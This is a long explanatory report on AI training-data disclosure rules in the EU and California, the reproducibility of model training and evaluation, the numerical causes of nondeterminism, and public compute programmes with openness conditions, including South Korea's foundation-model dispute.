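| Crawled websites | The crawler's name, behaviour and dates, and the top 10% of websites by amount of content | GPTBot; kinds of website, no names | ClaudeBot; kinds of website, and endings such as .com |
| User data | Yes or no, and which products it came from | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Yes, including chats that users allow it to use |
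| Synthetic data | The names of any models on the market that produced it | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed models | Types of model, no names |
| Other sources | A description | Work by professionals and vendors | "Acquired physical texts" |

Some of this vagueness comes from the template. The middle size band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Dolma 3's mix would fall in the same band as a corpus thousands of times smaller. Developers don't have to disclose the proportions of their sources, and they have to name only large public datasets, meaning those that exceed 3% of all the public data of their type. A lab that trained on Dolma 3's main mix would have to name Common Crawl and the academic PDFs, and perhaps the code collection if repeats count towards the size. Wikipedia, the separate collection of scientific papers and the mathematics pages would all fall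 below 3%. If none of OpenAI's other public datasets exceeded that share, it was within the rules in naming only Common Crawl.

The missing website names are harder to defend, because the template explicitly requires a list. For Gemini, Google (2026) listed sectors, such as education and law, instead of websites, and it used the same wording for Gemma 4. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most also didn't say which version of Common Crawl they had used. Common Crawl publishes dated snapshots, so a website's owner who knew the version could at least check whether it included their site.

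Enforcement got companies to publish some information about their training data. In January 2026, an exhaustive search found only five public summaries of training content, according to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before fines became possible on 2 August. These fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Dublin group had found 39 summaries by 7 August and 80 by early December, when AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* still listed 46 models without one. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

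The group gives each summary one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra received C+ and D+, and Claude Opus 5 received C and D+. The French company Pleias received A+ on both measures for one summary, and the first Apertus model received A and A+. These grades are based on the researchers' reading of the law, and the AI Office may interpret it differently.

### California's training-data law

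California's AB 2013 partly overlaps with the EU template. According to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, developers should document each dataset's source, owner, type, volume, dates and processing, any personal or copyrighted content, and whether they used synthetic data. California's law is more direct about copyrighted and personal content, because the EU template has no yes-or-no question about either. But the Institute for Law & AI explains that developers may give the size as a range or estimate, and Popular AI notes that the express requirements don't include a list of individual works. An illustrator might learn a dataset's name and collection period, but would then have to search the dataset independently for their own work.

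The law also applies to companies that substantially modify someone else's model. Goodwin (2026) lists only a few exemptions, including systems for security, aircraft operation and national defence.

Davis+Gilbert reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published documentation by the 1 January 2026 deadline, and notes that the law contains no penalties of its own. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had described their data only in broad terms. Both companies said their data may include copyrighted material, according to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Anthropic added that its data incidentally includes personal information from public web pages. These statements are too general to help anyone prove that a company used a particular book or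 photograph.

### Synthetic data and user data

Synthetic data are legally easier to publish than web text, because no outside author wrote them. After the main training run, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens of selected data. It labels about 58 billion of them as synthetic, including worked solutions to mathematics problems, and publishes them all. The obstacle to publishing synthetic data is usually commercial. A rival could use a large set of a model's answers to imitate it, and some AI companies' terms forbid customers from training competing models on their models' outputs.

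An outsider who wants to rebuild synthetic data needs the prompts, the name and version of the model that generated the data, and continued access to that model. If the model's owner retires it, only the published text remains. The Commission requires companies to name the models they used, partly so that people can tell when one company has trained on the output of another's model. Anthropic's answer, "large language models", is too general to show this.

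User data are the hardest to publish. Someone who lets a company train on a private conversation has not agreed to let strangers read it, and removing their name may not hide who they are if the conversation describes a rare illness or a dispute at work. Researchers who want to publish chats have to ask for permission before collecting them. The WildChat project gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for consent to release their conversations, and Ai2 used some of these conversations to train software that judges the quality of web pages.

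A summary is therefore often the most that a lab can responsibly publish about user data, but it needs to be clear. OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on interactions with the model. When asked about interactions with its other products, it answered "yes" and named ChatGPT. It presumably took the first question to be only about GPT-6 Astra itself, which was not yet on sale. A ChatGPT user who read only the first answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained the model on ChatGPT conversations.

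### Whether a summary can replace release

The case for summaries is that most people affected by training data don't need the data itself. A publisher wants to know whether a lab crawled its website, and a customer wants to know whether the lab trained on private chats. An honest one-page summary would serve them better than a dataset of several trillion tokens, and it wouldn't spread personal information and pirated books further. A lab can also write a good summary without releasing its data. The Dublin group gave Bria AI, which trains image generators on licensed pictures, a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness.

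Even a good summary leaves out a lot. A list of the top 10% of websites by size would omit most small blogs. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that the AI Office will not check individual works, so a rightsholder who sued would still have to prove that the lab had copied a particular work. Readers also cannot verify the summary without seeing the data.

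Researchers lose the most when labs withhold training data. They cannot repeat the training or find out whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or copied it from the data. A few hundred leaked questions can also make a test worthless, and those questions would not appear in any description of a ten-trillion-token corpus.

A searchable index would be a reasonable compromise for data that a lab can't publish. The lab, or an independent body with access, could report whether a passage or website is in the data without releasing the text. The Commission already recommends a modest, voluntary version, in which developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular website. An index would settle most questions about leaked tests and copied works, and nobody could rebuild the corpus from it. It would also give plaintiffs the evidence that Like Company lacked, so the labs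 with the most to hide are unlikely to offer one unless the law requires it.

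## Documenting a release so that others can reproduce it

A lab can publish its weights, code and data and still leave outsiders unable to get the same results. They may not know which version of the test software produced a score, or in what order the lab fed the training text to the model. How much the lab needs to document depends on what outsiders are trying to reproduce.

### Three levels of reproduction

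An outsider can rerun an evaluation by giving the published model the same test and comparing the score with the lab's. Retraining is harder: the outsider trains a new model from the published data and code and checks that it performs about as well as the original. The strictest goal is a new model whose weights match the original's bit for bit.

| Goal | What the outsider needs | Rough cost | What success shows |
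|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun an evaluation | The exact weights, questions, prompts, scoring code and sampling settings | From minutes on one chip for a short test to days for long tasks | The lab reported its score correctly |
| Retrain to similar results | The training data and code, and every setting | A day on eight chips for a very small model, millions of dollars for a large one | The recipe works |
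| Obtain identical weights | All of that, plus the order of the data and of every sum | Five to seven times the usual computing time in one well-documented case | The lab trained the model on the data it named, in the way it described |

Larger models take far more compute to retrain. Wiggers reports that the smallest Olmicro model, with 275 million parameters, takes about a day to pre-train on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. The largest takes about a week on 16 such servers, because it has ten times the parameters and is trained on twelve times as much text. *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary* gives an estimated cost of about $2.75 million for Olmo 3, or nearly 1.4 million H100-hours at $2 each.

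"Similar results" is a vague target unless someone knows how much the results vary by chance. If two training runs with different random seeds usually end a point apart on a test, a retrained model that scores half a point lower has successfully reproduced the original. A lab would have to train the same model several times to measure that variation, and few will do so when each run costs millions. Suites of small models offer a cheaper check. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the scores of the four smaller Olmicro models, which predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. An outsider could retrain only the small models and check whether their scores fit the same line.

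Similar results are enough for most researchers, but an auditor who suspects the lab of hiding something may need an exact match. *OPEN-1B* points out that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A model retrained without those data could get the same test scores, so only identical weights would show that the lab used the data it published and nothing else.

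### Model cards, datasheets and technical reports

In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and six colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. It would state why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, which uses to avoid, and who maintains it. Later that year Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a page or two stating what a model is for and giving its test results by group. Their example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates for older and younger men and women.

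Datasheets and model cards were mainly meant to stop people from using data and models for unsuitable purposes. A good datasheet helps someone rebuild a dataset, but a model card can follow the original proposal closely and still omit almost all the settings needed to retrain the model.

The term "model card" now covers anything from a short web page to a PDF of over a hundred pages about safety tests, and some cards appear late or never. A few contain exactly what a researcher needs. In the card for an early version of its Prelude 9B model, the European consortium OpenEuroLLM explained how to calculate the number of tokens used to train each checkpoint. Every iteration used 2,048 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so the checkpoint from iteration 124,800 had been trained on 124,800 × 2,048 × 4,096 tokens, or about 1.05 trillion.

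A technical report explains how the developers built the model and, if they are candid, what went wrong. The company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a small model whose training outsiders can check step by step. The company's report describes a fault in the attention software that made training gradually less stable after about 116 billion tokens, and explains the fix. Someone who retrained the model from only a list of settings might lose weeks to the same fault.

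Public information can still be hard to use. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) announced a new model from Marin, a project that develops its models in public. Everything needed to reproduce the model was already on GitHub and the chat service Discord, but the full technical report was due a month later. Until it came out, a reader would have had to work out which of many messages and code changes described the final run.

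### The record of a training run

Configuration files contain the settings the software actually used, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of layers. They are more reliable than a report, whose author may have rounded a number or described an earlier plan. Private companies sometimes publish them. NVIDIA's *Stage 0* documents the pre-training of the company's Nemotron 3 Super model, including its 88 layers and the function that starts the training.

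The settings produce the same result only in the same environment. A release should therefore list the version of each piece of software, the type and number of chips, and how the lab divided the work among them. Developers can package most of the software in a container, a bundle that runs the same way on different computers.

Training also involves chance, since the starting weights are random and the software shuffles the data. A computer generates these random choices from a number called a seed. Gensyn used the seed 42 for all of them, but publishing a seed is not enough to make a run reproducible, because the same seed gives different sequences on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU. Ordinary data-loading software also shuffles the text differently when the number of chips changes, so Gensyn wrote its own software to fix one order for the whole run. Adding chips then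 changes only which chip processes which passage.

Training logs record how the model's error fell, how fast the run went, and where it stopped and restarted. They are most useful together with checkpoints. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that, late in training, starts to make fewer grammatical mistakes in Norwegian but get more names wrong. A researcher could use the checkpoints to find when the change happened, then look in the logs and configuration for possible causes.

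OpenEuroLLM published Prelude 9B with all of these on 2 December 2026, but it was still preparing to release the data for the final training phase, roughly two trillion of the ten trillion tokens. Researchers can compare the model before and after that phase but cannot repeat the phase.

A file hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. If even one bit of the weights changes, the hash changes too, so a user can tell whether a download is complete and unaltered. A digital signature adds proof of who published the file. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a common tool for signing models. Neither a hash nor a signature shows how the lab made the model, and a signed model can still contain a backdoor.

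A change log gives the date and content of each update. It matters most for models behind an API, because the company can replace them without the user noticing. OpenAI offers "pinned" versions and promises not to make changes that affect their output. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) says that nobody has yet clearly shown how well OpenAI keeps this promise.

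The newest kind of document is the AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components. Companies already use such lists to find which of their products contain a faulty piece of code, and the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. After researchers found illegal images in the public dataset LAION-5B in 2023, a company with complete bills of materials could have searched them for every model trained on the dataset. But a bill of materials lists a model's components without the steps used to build it, so it is more useful for tracing a problem than for reproducing a model.

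### Why identical code can give different results

Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round the rest. Double precision, the usual format for scientific work, keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. In exact arithmetic the grouping of a sum makes no difference, but in double precision it can:

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ = 0

The exact value of −10¹⁶ + 1 is −9,999,999,999,999,999. At that size, double precision can store only even whole numbers, so the computer rounds the sum to −10¹⁶ and the 1 disappears.

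AI chips often add thousands of numbers by splitting them into groups, adding each group separately, and then combining the subtotals. Suppose they have to add 10¹⁶, 1, −10¹⁶ and 1. The right answer is 2.

- One chip that adds from left to right loses the first 1 and gets 1.
- Two chips that take two neighbouring numbers each get 10¹⁶ and −10¹⁶, which add up to 0.
- Two chips that take alternate numbers get 0 and 2, which add up to 2.

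The numbers inside a model are rarely this extreme, so the differences usually affect only the last digits. But models use much coarser formats than double precision. In BF16, a common one, 256 + 1 gives 256.

During training, each chip calculates corrections to the model's weights from its own share of the text, and the software averages them across all the chips. If a lab trains on 64 chips instead of 48, the software groups the sums differently and the lab ends up with different weights. The type of chip also affects the weights. According to *OPEN-1B*, some hardware rounds once when it calculates a × b + c and some rounds twice, and Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero.

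The batch size has a similar effect when people use a finished model. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests can determine how it splits a sum. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) identifies code that splits part of the attention calculation into a number of pieces set by the batch size. *CoRun* (2026) explains that the same prompt with the same seed can therefore produce different text depending on what other people ask at that moment.

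This can happen even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change the choice, and every later token depends on that choice. *DiFR* (2025) notes that in mixture-of-experts models, other requests in the batch can also affect which experts handle a token.

These differences can be larger than the gap between many rival models on a leaderboard. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on one 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy changed by up to nine percentage points depending on the batch size, the number of GPUs and their generation. Some of its answers also differed in length by thousands of tokens. Other models may vary less.

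### What it costs to get the same bits

In September 2025, the American company Thinking Machines Lab published GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, an 8-billion-parameter model gave identical output in 1,000 runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 61.5% at first, and about 34% after the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, improved the method.

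That is acceptable in a laboratory but expensive for a company with millions of users. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output forced the whole batch onto the slower programs and cut throughput by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests this may be why deterministic inference is mostly confined to debugging and verification. *CoRun* keeps the faster programs and pads the batches so that the server does the calculation the same way each time.

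Other work removes further sources of variation. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) keeps the order of additions the same however many GPUs share a model. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports bit-identical outputs from one important type of layer on three generations of Nvidia chips. But *Vosti* (2026) warns that even with fixed arithmetic, results can differ if the server's scheduler or memory supplies different inputs.

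Labs have their own reasons to want repeatable training runs. Engineers can find the cause of a failure much faster when they can reproduce it. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* distinguishes a low-overhead version, with fixed seeds on the same hardware and software, from full bitwise determinism. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, although fixing the order of the sums in the attention calculation can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. Its scheduling method speeds up the slowest part of that calculation by up to 1.28 times. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior*, DeepSeek made its whole training system for DeepSeek-V4 deterministic.

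Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, has given labs another reason to make their computations exactly reproducible. One program usually generates the attempts and another updates the weights, and small numerical differences between the two can make training unstable. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates a run in which the two programs' results match bit for bit, and the instructions are public. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) addresses the same problem when the two programs divide the model differently among chips. Outsiders benefit from this work only if the lab also publishes the code and data.

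Gensyn documented the training of Open-1B so that others can reproduce it, using software that produces bit-identical results on CPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs. It trained the model on 48 H100s and published a hash of the training state at every step, along with a checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor can replay a step on a single machine and compare the resulting hash with the published one. Gensyn had already tested this during training, because the run stopped several times and the repeated steps had to match the earlier ones.

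The reproducible software ran about five times slower than ordinary software, and computing the hashes slowed training further. Training took 27.8 days, but it would have taken about four at the speed Gensyn measured for ordinary software. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $64,000 instead of $9,400.

Auditing is also slow. Judging by Gensyn's speed measurements, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and more than two years to replay the whole run. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check different steps. If they covered a random tenth of the steps, they would have only a one-in-ten chance of catching a lab that had tampered with a single step. Auditors also depend on Gensyn's arithmetic library, which the company calls proprietary. For now, the method works for a small model with modest scores, and nobody has publicly applied anything like it to a frontier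 model.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference and in favour of keeping a model's variability. This is a fair point about evaluation, because a repeatable score may still be a lucky one. A lab tells readers more about a model by reporting the average and spread of several runs than by reporting a single repeatable run. But an average can't show that weights came from a particular dataset, so the argument doesn't apply to audits of training.

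### From a download to a matching score

Gensyn also carried out an ordinary reproduction. It compared Open-1B with OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model that Ai2 released in April 2025, by running Ai2's model through the same tests.

1. **Weights.** Ai2 distributes the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as `allenai/OLMo-2-0425-1B`. Gensyn chose the checkpoint `stage1-step1907359-tokens4001B`, saved at the end of the main training stage after about 4 trillion tokens. The default download is a later version with more training, which would have been the wrong model to test.
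2. **Test software.** Gensyn used OLMES, Ai2's evaluation code. Ai2 provides installation instructions that specify Python 3.10 or later and an optional package for running on GPUs. Gensyn kept to one fixed version, so an update could not change the test halfway through.
3. **Task.** A single command names the model, the test and a folder for the results. The name of the test also fixes the questions, the prompt format and the scoring. Gensyn ran MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four possible answers each, in the format where the model picks a letter.
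4. **Comparison.** Gensyn got 26.9%, exactly the figure in Ai2's report.

The match shows that the files and instructions work. It is weaker evidence about the model, because guessing would score 25%.

Ai2's report gave no scores for five of the ten tests that OLMES combines into one average. Gensyn had to calculate the average itself and got 61.5, but had no official figure to compare it with.

Retraining the model would be possible but much more expensive. For its OLMo 2 models, Ai2 names the two collections of training data, `OLMo-mix-1124` and `Dolmino-mix-1124`, and gives a command that starts the training. The main stage trains about 1.5 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP. That is 25,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or $50,000 at $2 an hour. The new weights would still differ slightly from Ai2's, because the release does not fully specify the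 order in which numbers are added during training.

### How often reproductions succeed

Angermeir and colleagues started with 85 papers that used language models, all from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, but only 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. Thirteen of those 18 were in fact incomplete or impossible to run. The team put the other five into containers, ran each several times, and checked whether the published result fell within the range expected to contain 95% of new results. They could not fully reproduce any of the five, though two seemed partly reproducible.

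Missing or broken material thus stopped far more reproductions than randomness did. The study was limited to OpenAI's models and academic papers about them, and did not cover the company's own claims. OpenAI may also have changed the models in the meantime, which cannot happen with weights that a researcher has downloaded.

Earlier attempts to reproduce machine learning research succeeded more often. In 2019 the researcher Edward Raff reported that attempts to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code succeeded for 162 of them (64%). Odd Erik Gundersen and colleagues later selected 30 highly cited AI studies. They dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get, and reproduced 11 of the other 22 at least partly. Their success rate was 86% for papers that shared both code and data, and 33% for papers that shared only data.

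These rates are not directly comparable, because the teams chose different papers and defined success differently. But Gundersen's comparison suggests that publishing code makes results much more likely to be reproduced, though researchers who share their code may also be more careful in general. None of these teams tried to retrain anything close to a frontier model.

### What an evaluation report needs

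Outsiders often can't reproduce the test scores a lab reports for a new model. Wan and colleagues asked whether companies publish the code and prompts needed to repeat their tests of capabilities, risks and safeguards, and found that companies often gave too little detail.

The exact prompts matter, including any worked examples and hidden instructions that come before the question. The scoring code matters because it determines whether "42.0" counts as "42". Sampling settings include the temperature, the maximum answer length and the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in four attempts 76% of the time, so a lab could honestly report either figure. Given the nine-point differences described earlier, a careful report would also list the hardware, the number format and the batch size.

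A model's answers to individual prompts are more useful than its total scores. Ai2's *olmo eval*, a newer testing tool, lets developers compare results prompt by prompt and judge whether a small improvement is only noise. Even careful developers publish figures that differ slightly. Wiggers gives Olmicro 2.7B an average of 56.5 and its rival SmolLM3 56.7, while Ai2's technical report gives 56.6 and 56.9. The differences are trivial, but a reader trying to reproduce either model's average would want to know why the two sources differ.

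The report also needs to state how much the test overlaps with the training data. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, but 5% of the questions were in its training data and it has memorised the answers. It will score 62%, and two points are often enough to put a model ahead of its competitors. None of the companies that Wan and colleagues scored disclosed this overlap adequately, not even IBM, which got 95 out of 100 overall. A lab already has both sets of text and needs only to compare them to measure the overlap.

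Labs have good reason to keep some test questions secret, since published questions can leak into training data and some tests of dangerous knowledge would help an attacker. A lab could still publish a few sample questions and a hash of the full set, and let an independent body hold the rest and repeat the test. The risk of leaks doesn't justify withholding the sampling settings or the amount of overlap with the training data, since neither would help anyone cheat.

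### A checklist

Meta's Muse Spark Open is easy to download and use. PyTorch describes the model's weights, fast code for running it, and tools for fine-tuning, but Meta apparently published neither the training data nor the pre-training code. The Olmicro base models come much closer to being reproducible because Ai2 released their data, code, logs and optimizer states. But Ai2 also reported mathematics scores for versions with further training, and it did not release those versions or their post-training code.

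| | Downloadable release | Reproducible release |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The final version | The final version and checkpoints, each with a hash |
| Data | A general description | The data, or scripts that rebuild them, and the order of training |
| Code | Enough to run the model | Code for preparing data, training, post-training and testing, at a fixed version |
| Settings | Recommended settings for users | The configuration file and random seed of every run behind a published result |
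| Environment | Minimum hardware | Exact software versions, and the type, number and arrangement of chips |
| Training record | None, or a summary | Full logs, including failures and restarts |
| Test results | A table of scores | Prompts, scoring code, sampling settings, individual answers and overlap with the training data |
| Updates | The newest version | A dated change log, with old versions still available |

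## Openness as a condition of public compute, money and data

Most companies need a reason to make a reproducible release, because it takes time and money and gives rivals a free copy of their work. Governments can provide one, since many developers can't afford enough chips or data, and a public body that supplies them can demand usage reports, milestones and published results in return.

### Free time for published work

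The oldest arrangement of this kind, which was not designed for AI, covers outside scientists who use the US Department of Energy's large research facilities, including its supercomputers. The department charges them nothing if they intend to publish their results in the open literature, but it charges the full cost of proprietary work, whose results the user keeps secret.

The department's INCITE programme awards up to 60% of the available time on the supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. INCITE (2024) accepts proposals from companies and foreign researchers, and it welcomes AI projects. Applicants submit their methods, milestones and the amount of computing time they need between mid-April and late June. Outside scientists judge the merit of each proposal, and computing specialists check whether the software can use the machine efficiently. In the past, a quarter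 to a third of new proposals have succeeded. The winners hear at the end of October and start work in January.

A typical award is 500,000 to 2 million node-hours on Frontier or Aurora, the two largest machines. A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer. Each node in Frontier has four AMD chips with a combined peak of about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so at an assumed 30% utilisation, 2 million node-hours provide:

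(2 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (1.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.3 ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is nearly enough to train the 40-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier.

Project leaders have to report every quarter. At Argonne, the 2026 reports were due on the first of April, July and October, and the year-end report is due on 1 February 2027, according to ALCF's *Quarterly and Year-End Reporting*. On Oak Ridge's form for the final report, OLCF's *2026 INCITE Project Closeout Report*, the researchers describe their results, but the centre's staff fill in how many hours the project used. Unlike a regulator checking a private lab, the centre does not have to rely on the user's own figures.

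The centres can also enforce their deadlines. They may take back computing time from projects that leave much of it unused, and INCITE has refused to renew some multi-year projects that made too little progress. Under an archived version of OLCF's *Project Reporting Policy*, the centre stopped accepting a project's computing jobs when a report was one month late, and locked everyone on the project out of all its machines when it was three months late.

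INCITE is much less strict about release. Its general policies set no deadline for publication and no penalty for a project that never publishes, though each centre also has its own user agreement. Users pay only for proprietary use, and only secret results count as proprietary, so they may run secret software on secret data for free. Weights that a lab trained on Frontier and kept to itself would probably count as secret results. But a lab that published the weights could keep its training code and data private without paying.

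EuroHPC, the joint body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, similarly gives companies free access if they commit to publishing the results of their work (Nagar and Eaves, 2025, *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*).

### Paying for models

Newer programmes pay developers to build models, so they have to settle what happens to the models afterwards. In August 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage led the teams. The ministry planned to eliminate one team every six months. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reports that the ministry gave the teams credit for proposing to let other companies use their models commercially.

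The state offered each team that needed chips either 512 Nvidia B200s or 1,024 H100s. It also set aside 10 billion won to buy training data for all the teams and 20 billion won for broadcast video, and gave each team another 2.8 billion won for its own datasets. The Korea Times (2025) put the government's investment at around 200 billion won ($136 million).

| Scheme | What the recipient gets | Reports and deadlines | What the recipient releases | Results |
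|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE (US) | Usually 500,000 to 2 million node-hours on Frontier or Aurora | Quarterly and final reports | Findings | Mostly scientific papers |
| Large AI Grand Challenge (EU) | €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours for each of four winners | One year to use the time | The model, for non-commercial use at least, or the findings | A 30-billion-parameter model from the Latvian company Tilde, under a licence that also allows commercial use |
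| National foundation model project (South Korea) | Up to about 1,000 B200s per team, plus data | A review and elimination about every six months | Models that other companies may use commercially, under each team's own open-source policy | Several large models, with technical documents |
| GENIAC (Japan) | Support with computing | Targets for each project | Differs by project | Mostly specialised models |
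| NSF–Nvidia award to Ai2 (US) | About $152 million in money and technology | A major release about 18 months in | Fully open models, with tools and documentation | Main release due in early 2027 |

Japan's terms are the most flexible. METI's *List of developers selected for the computational resource support program* includes companies working on anime, pharmacy and paper forms. The one-page project summaries from NEDO, the funding agency, have labels for source code, the model and development know-how. NexaScience, which builds software for automated research, plans to sell its model as a service and also publish the model and code as part of a free program. Nishika promised a model that would run on an ordinary computer with 8 gigabytes of memory and follow a requested output format at least 80% of the time. An outsider could easily check that promise if Nishika published the model.

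The American award did less to change its recipient's behaviour, because Ai2 already published its models, data and code and gave up nothing to meet the conditions. The National Science Foundation says it paid its share from a programme for mid-sized research infrastructure, which puts an open model in roughly the same category as a shared laboratory instrument. NVIDIA promises access to the training data, tools for searching it, and training for young researchers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Ai2 would share datasets and evaluations before the main release. The award helps an open developer do more, but it is not evidence that money can persuade a closed one to open up.

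Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies donate computing credits and other resources to the National AI Research Resource, another American scheme, for use by researchers, teachers and small businesses. Nagar and Eaves estimate its total capacity at only about 5,000 H100s. India runs a cloud marketplace for researchers and entrepreneurs, and also sponsors its own model builders. Telangana Today's *Three more teams to power India AI mission* (2025) names Soket AI, Gan AI and Gnani AI among them.

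### Did the Korean teams train from scratch?

South Korea wanted open models, but according to Digital Today, the project notice also required each team to design and pre-train its own model, and ruled out fine-tuned versions of foreign ones. On 1 January 2026, two weeks before the first elimination, Ko Seok-hyun, who runs the start-up Sionic AI, accused Upstage of breaking this rule. He claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

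Ko's main evidence was a comparison of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which keep the numbers passing through a model within a steady range. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* gives the claimed similarity as 96.8% in some sections. The measure was cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows and checks how closely they point in the same direction. This measure can mislead when all the numbers are positive and close to the same value, as LayerNorm parameters often are. Take two short lists:

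- A = (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8)
- B = (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8)

Multiplying the lists term by term and adding the products gives 4.00. The squares of the numbers in each list add up to 4.16. The cosine similarity is therefore 4.00 ÷ 4.16, or about 96%, even though the ups and downs in A are unrelated to those in B. If we first subtract the average of 1 from every number, the similarity falls to zero. Ko's 96.8% could therefore easily have come from two unrelated models.

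Upstage replied the next day at a public session for about 70 people from industry and government, with some 2,000 more watching online. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints. According to Digital Today, Kim also compared the two models' tokenizers, the lists of words and word pieces that each model reads. Solar Open's list had 196,000 entries, and about 80,000 of them (41%) were also in the Chinese model's list. The shared entries made up 53% of the Chinese model's smaller list. Both percentages are below the 70% that Kim gave as normal for related tokenizers.

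One of Kim's arguments was weak. He pointed out that the disputed parameters make up about 0.0004% of the model, and concluded that the other 99.9996% was completely different. But Ko had shown nothing about the rest, and a small match can expose a copy, as a shared misprint can in a book.

The logs and checkpoints were better evidence. A model with random weights can do little better than guess evenly among its 196,000 tokens, so its error starts at about 12.2 on the usual scale (the natural logarithm of 196,000). A model that starts from someone else's trained weights will normally begin much lower. Someone could invent a log, but an outsider with the checkpoints can run each one and check whether its error matches the log. Ko apologised, according to Digital Today. The organisers still put Upstage's entry through another round of verification, KoreaTechDesk reported.

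Naver Cloud was the team that broke the rule. Its model could process video and sound through encoders, components that turn images or audio into numbers the rest of the model can use. Naver's own technical report stated that it had taken these encoders from an existing open model and left their weights unchanged. The ministry disqualified Naver on 15 January, although its test scores alone would have got it through the first cut. In the ministry's briefing, transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that using outside encoders was common, and that the problem was using the weights as they were. After the evaluation was over, Naver said that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed part was small.

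The licence on the encoders allowed Naver to use them, and reuse is one of the main reasons for publishing weights, so a rule about independence can conflict with a policy of openness. Japan made the opposite choice, and a 2026 NEDO project summary describes a security company, Asilla, building its model on Alibaba's Qwen. Korea's rule makes sense if the aim is to have engineers at home who can train a large model without help, while Japan's approach suits a country that mainly wants useful products soon.

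The ministry had ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). They also criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited other people's work, but treated this as an ethical failing and not a reason to disqualify them. The teams supplied the documents themselves, and Naver was caught because its report was frank. A funder that relies on such reports without also inspecting the weights gives the next team a reason to write a vaguer one.

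Even genuine training logs would not show whether a team that started from random weights had trained on another model's answers, because the error would still fall as expected. Gensyn's Open-1B comes closest to allowing a full check, because its training steps can be replayed. But Gensyn's method is much slower, and a Korean team with six months between eliminations could hardly have used it. *OPEN-1B* also acknowledges that the model's design borrows from Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma, so a model can have a familiar design and still be trained entirely from scratch.

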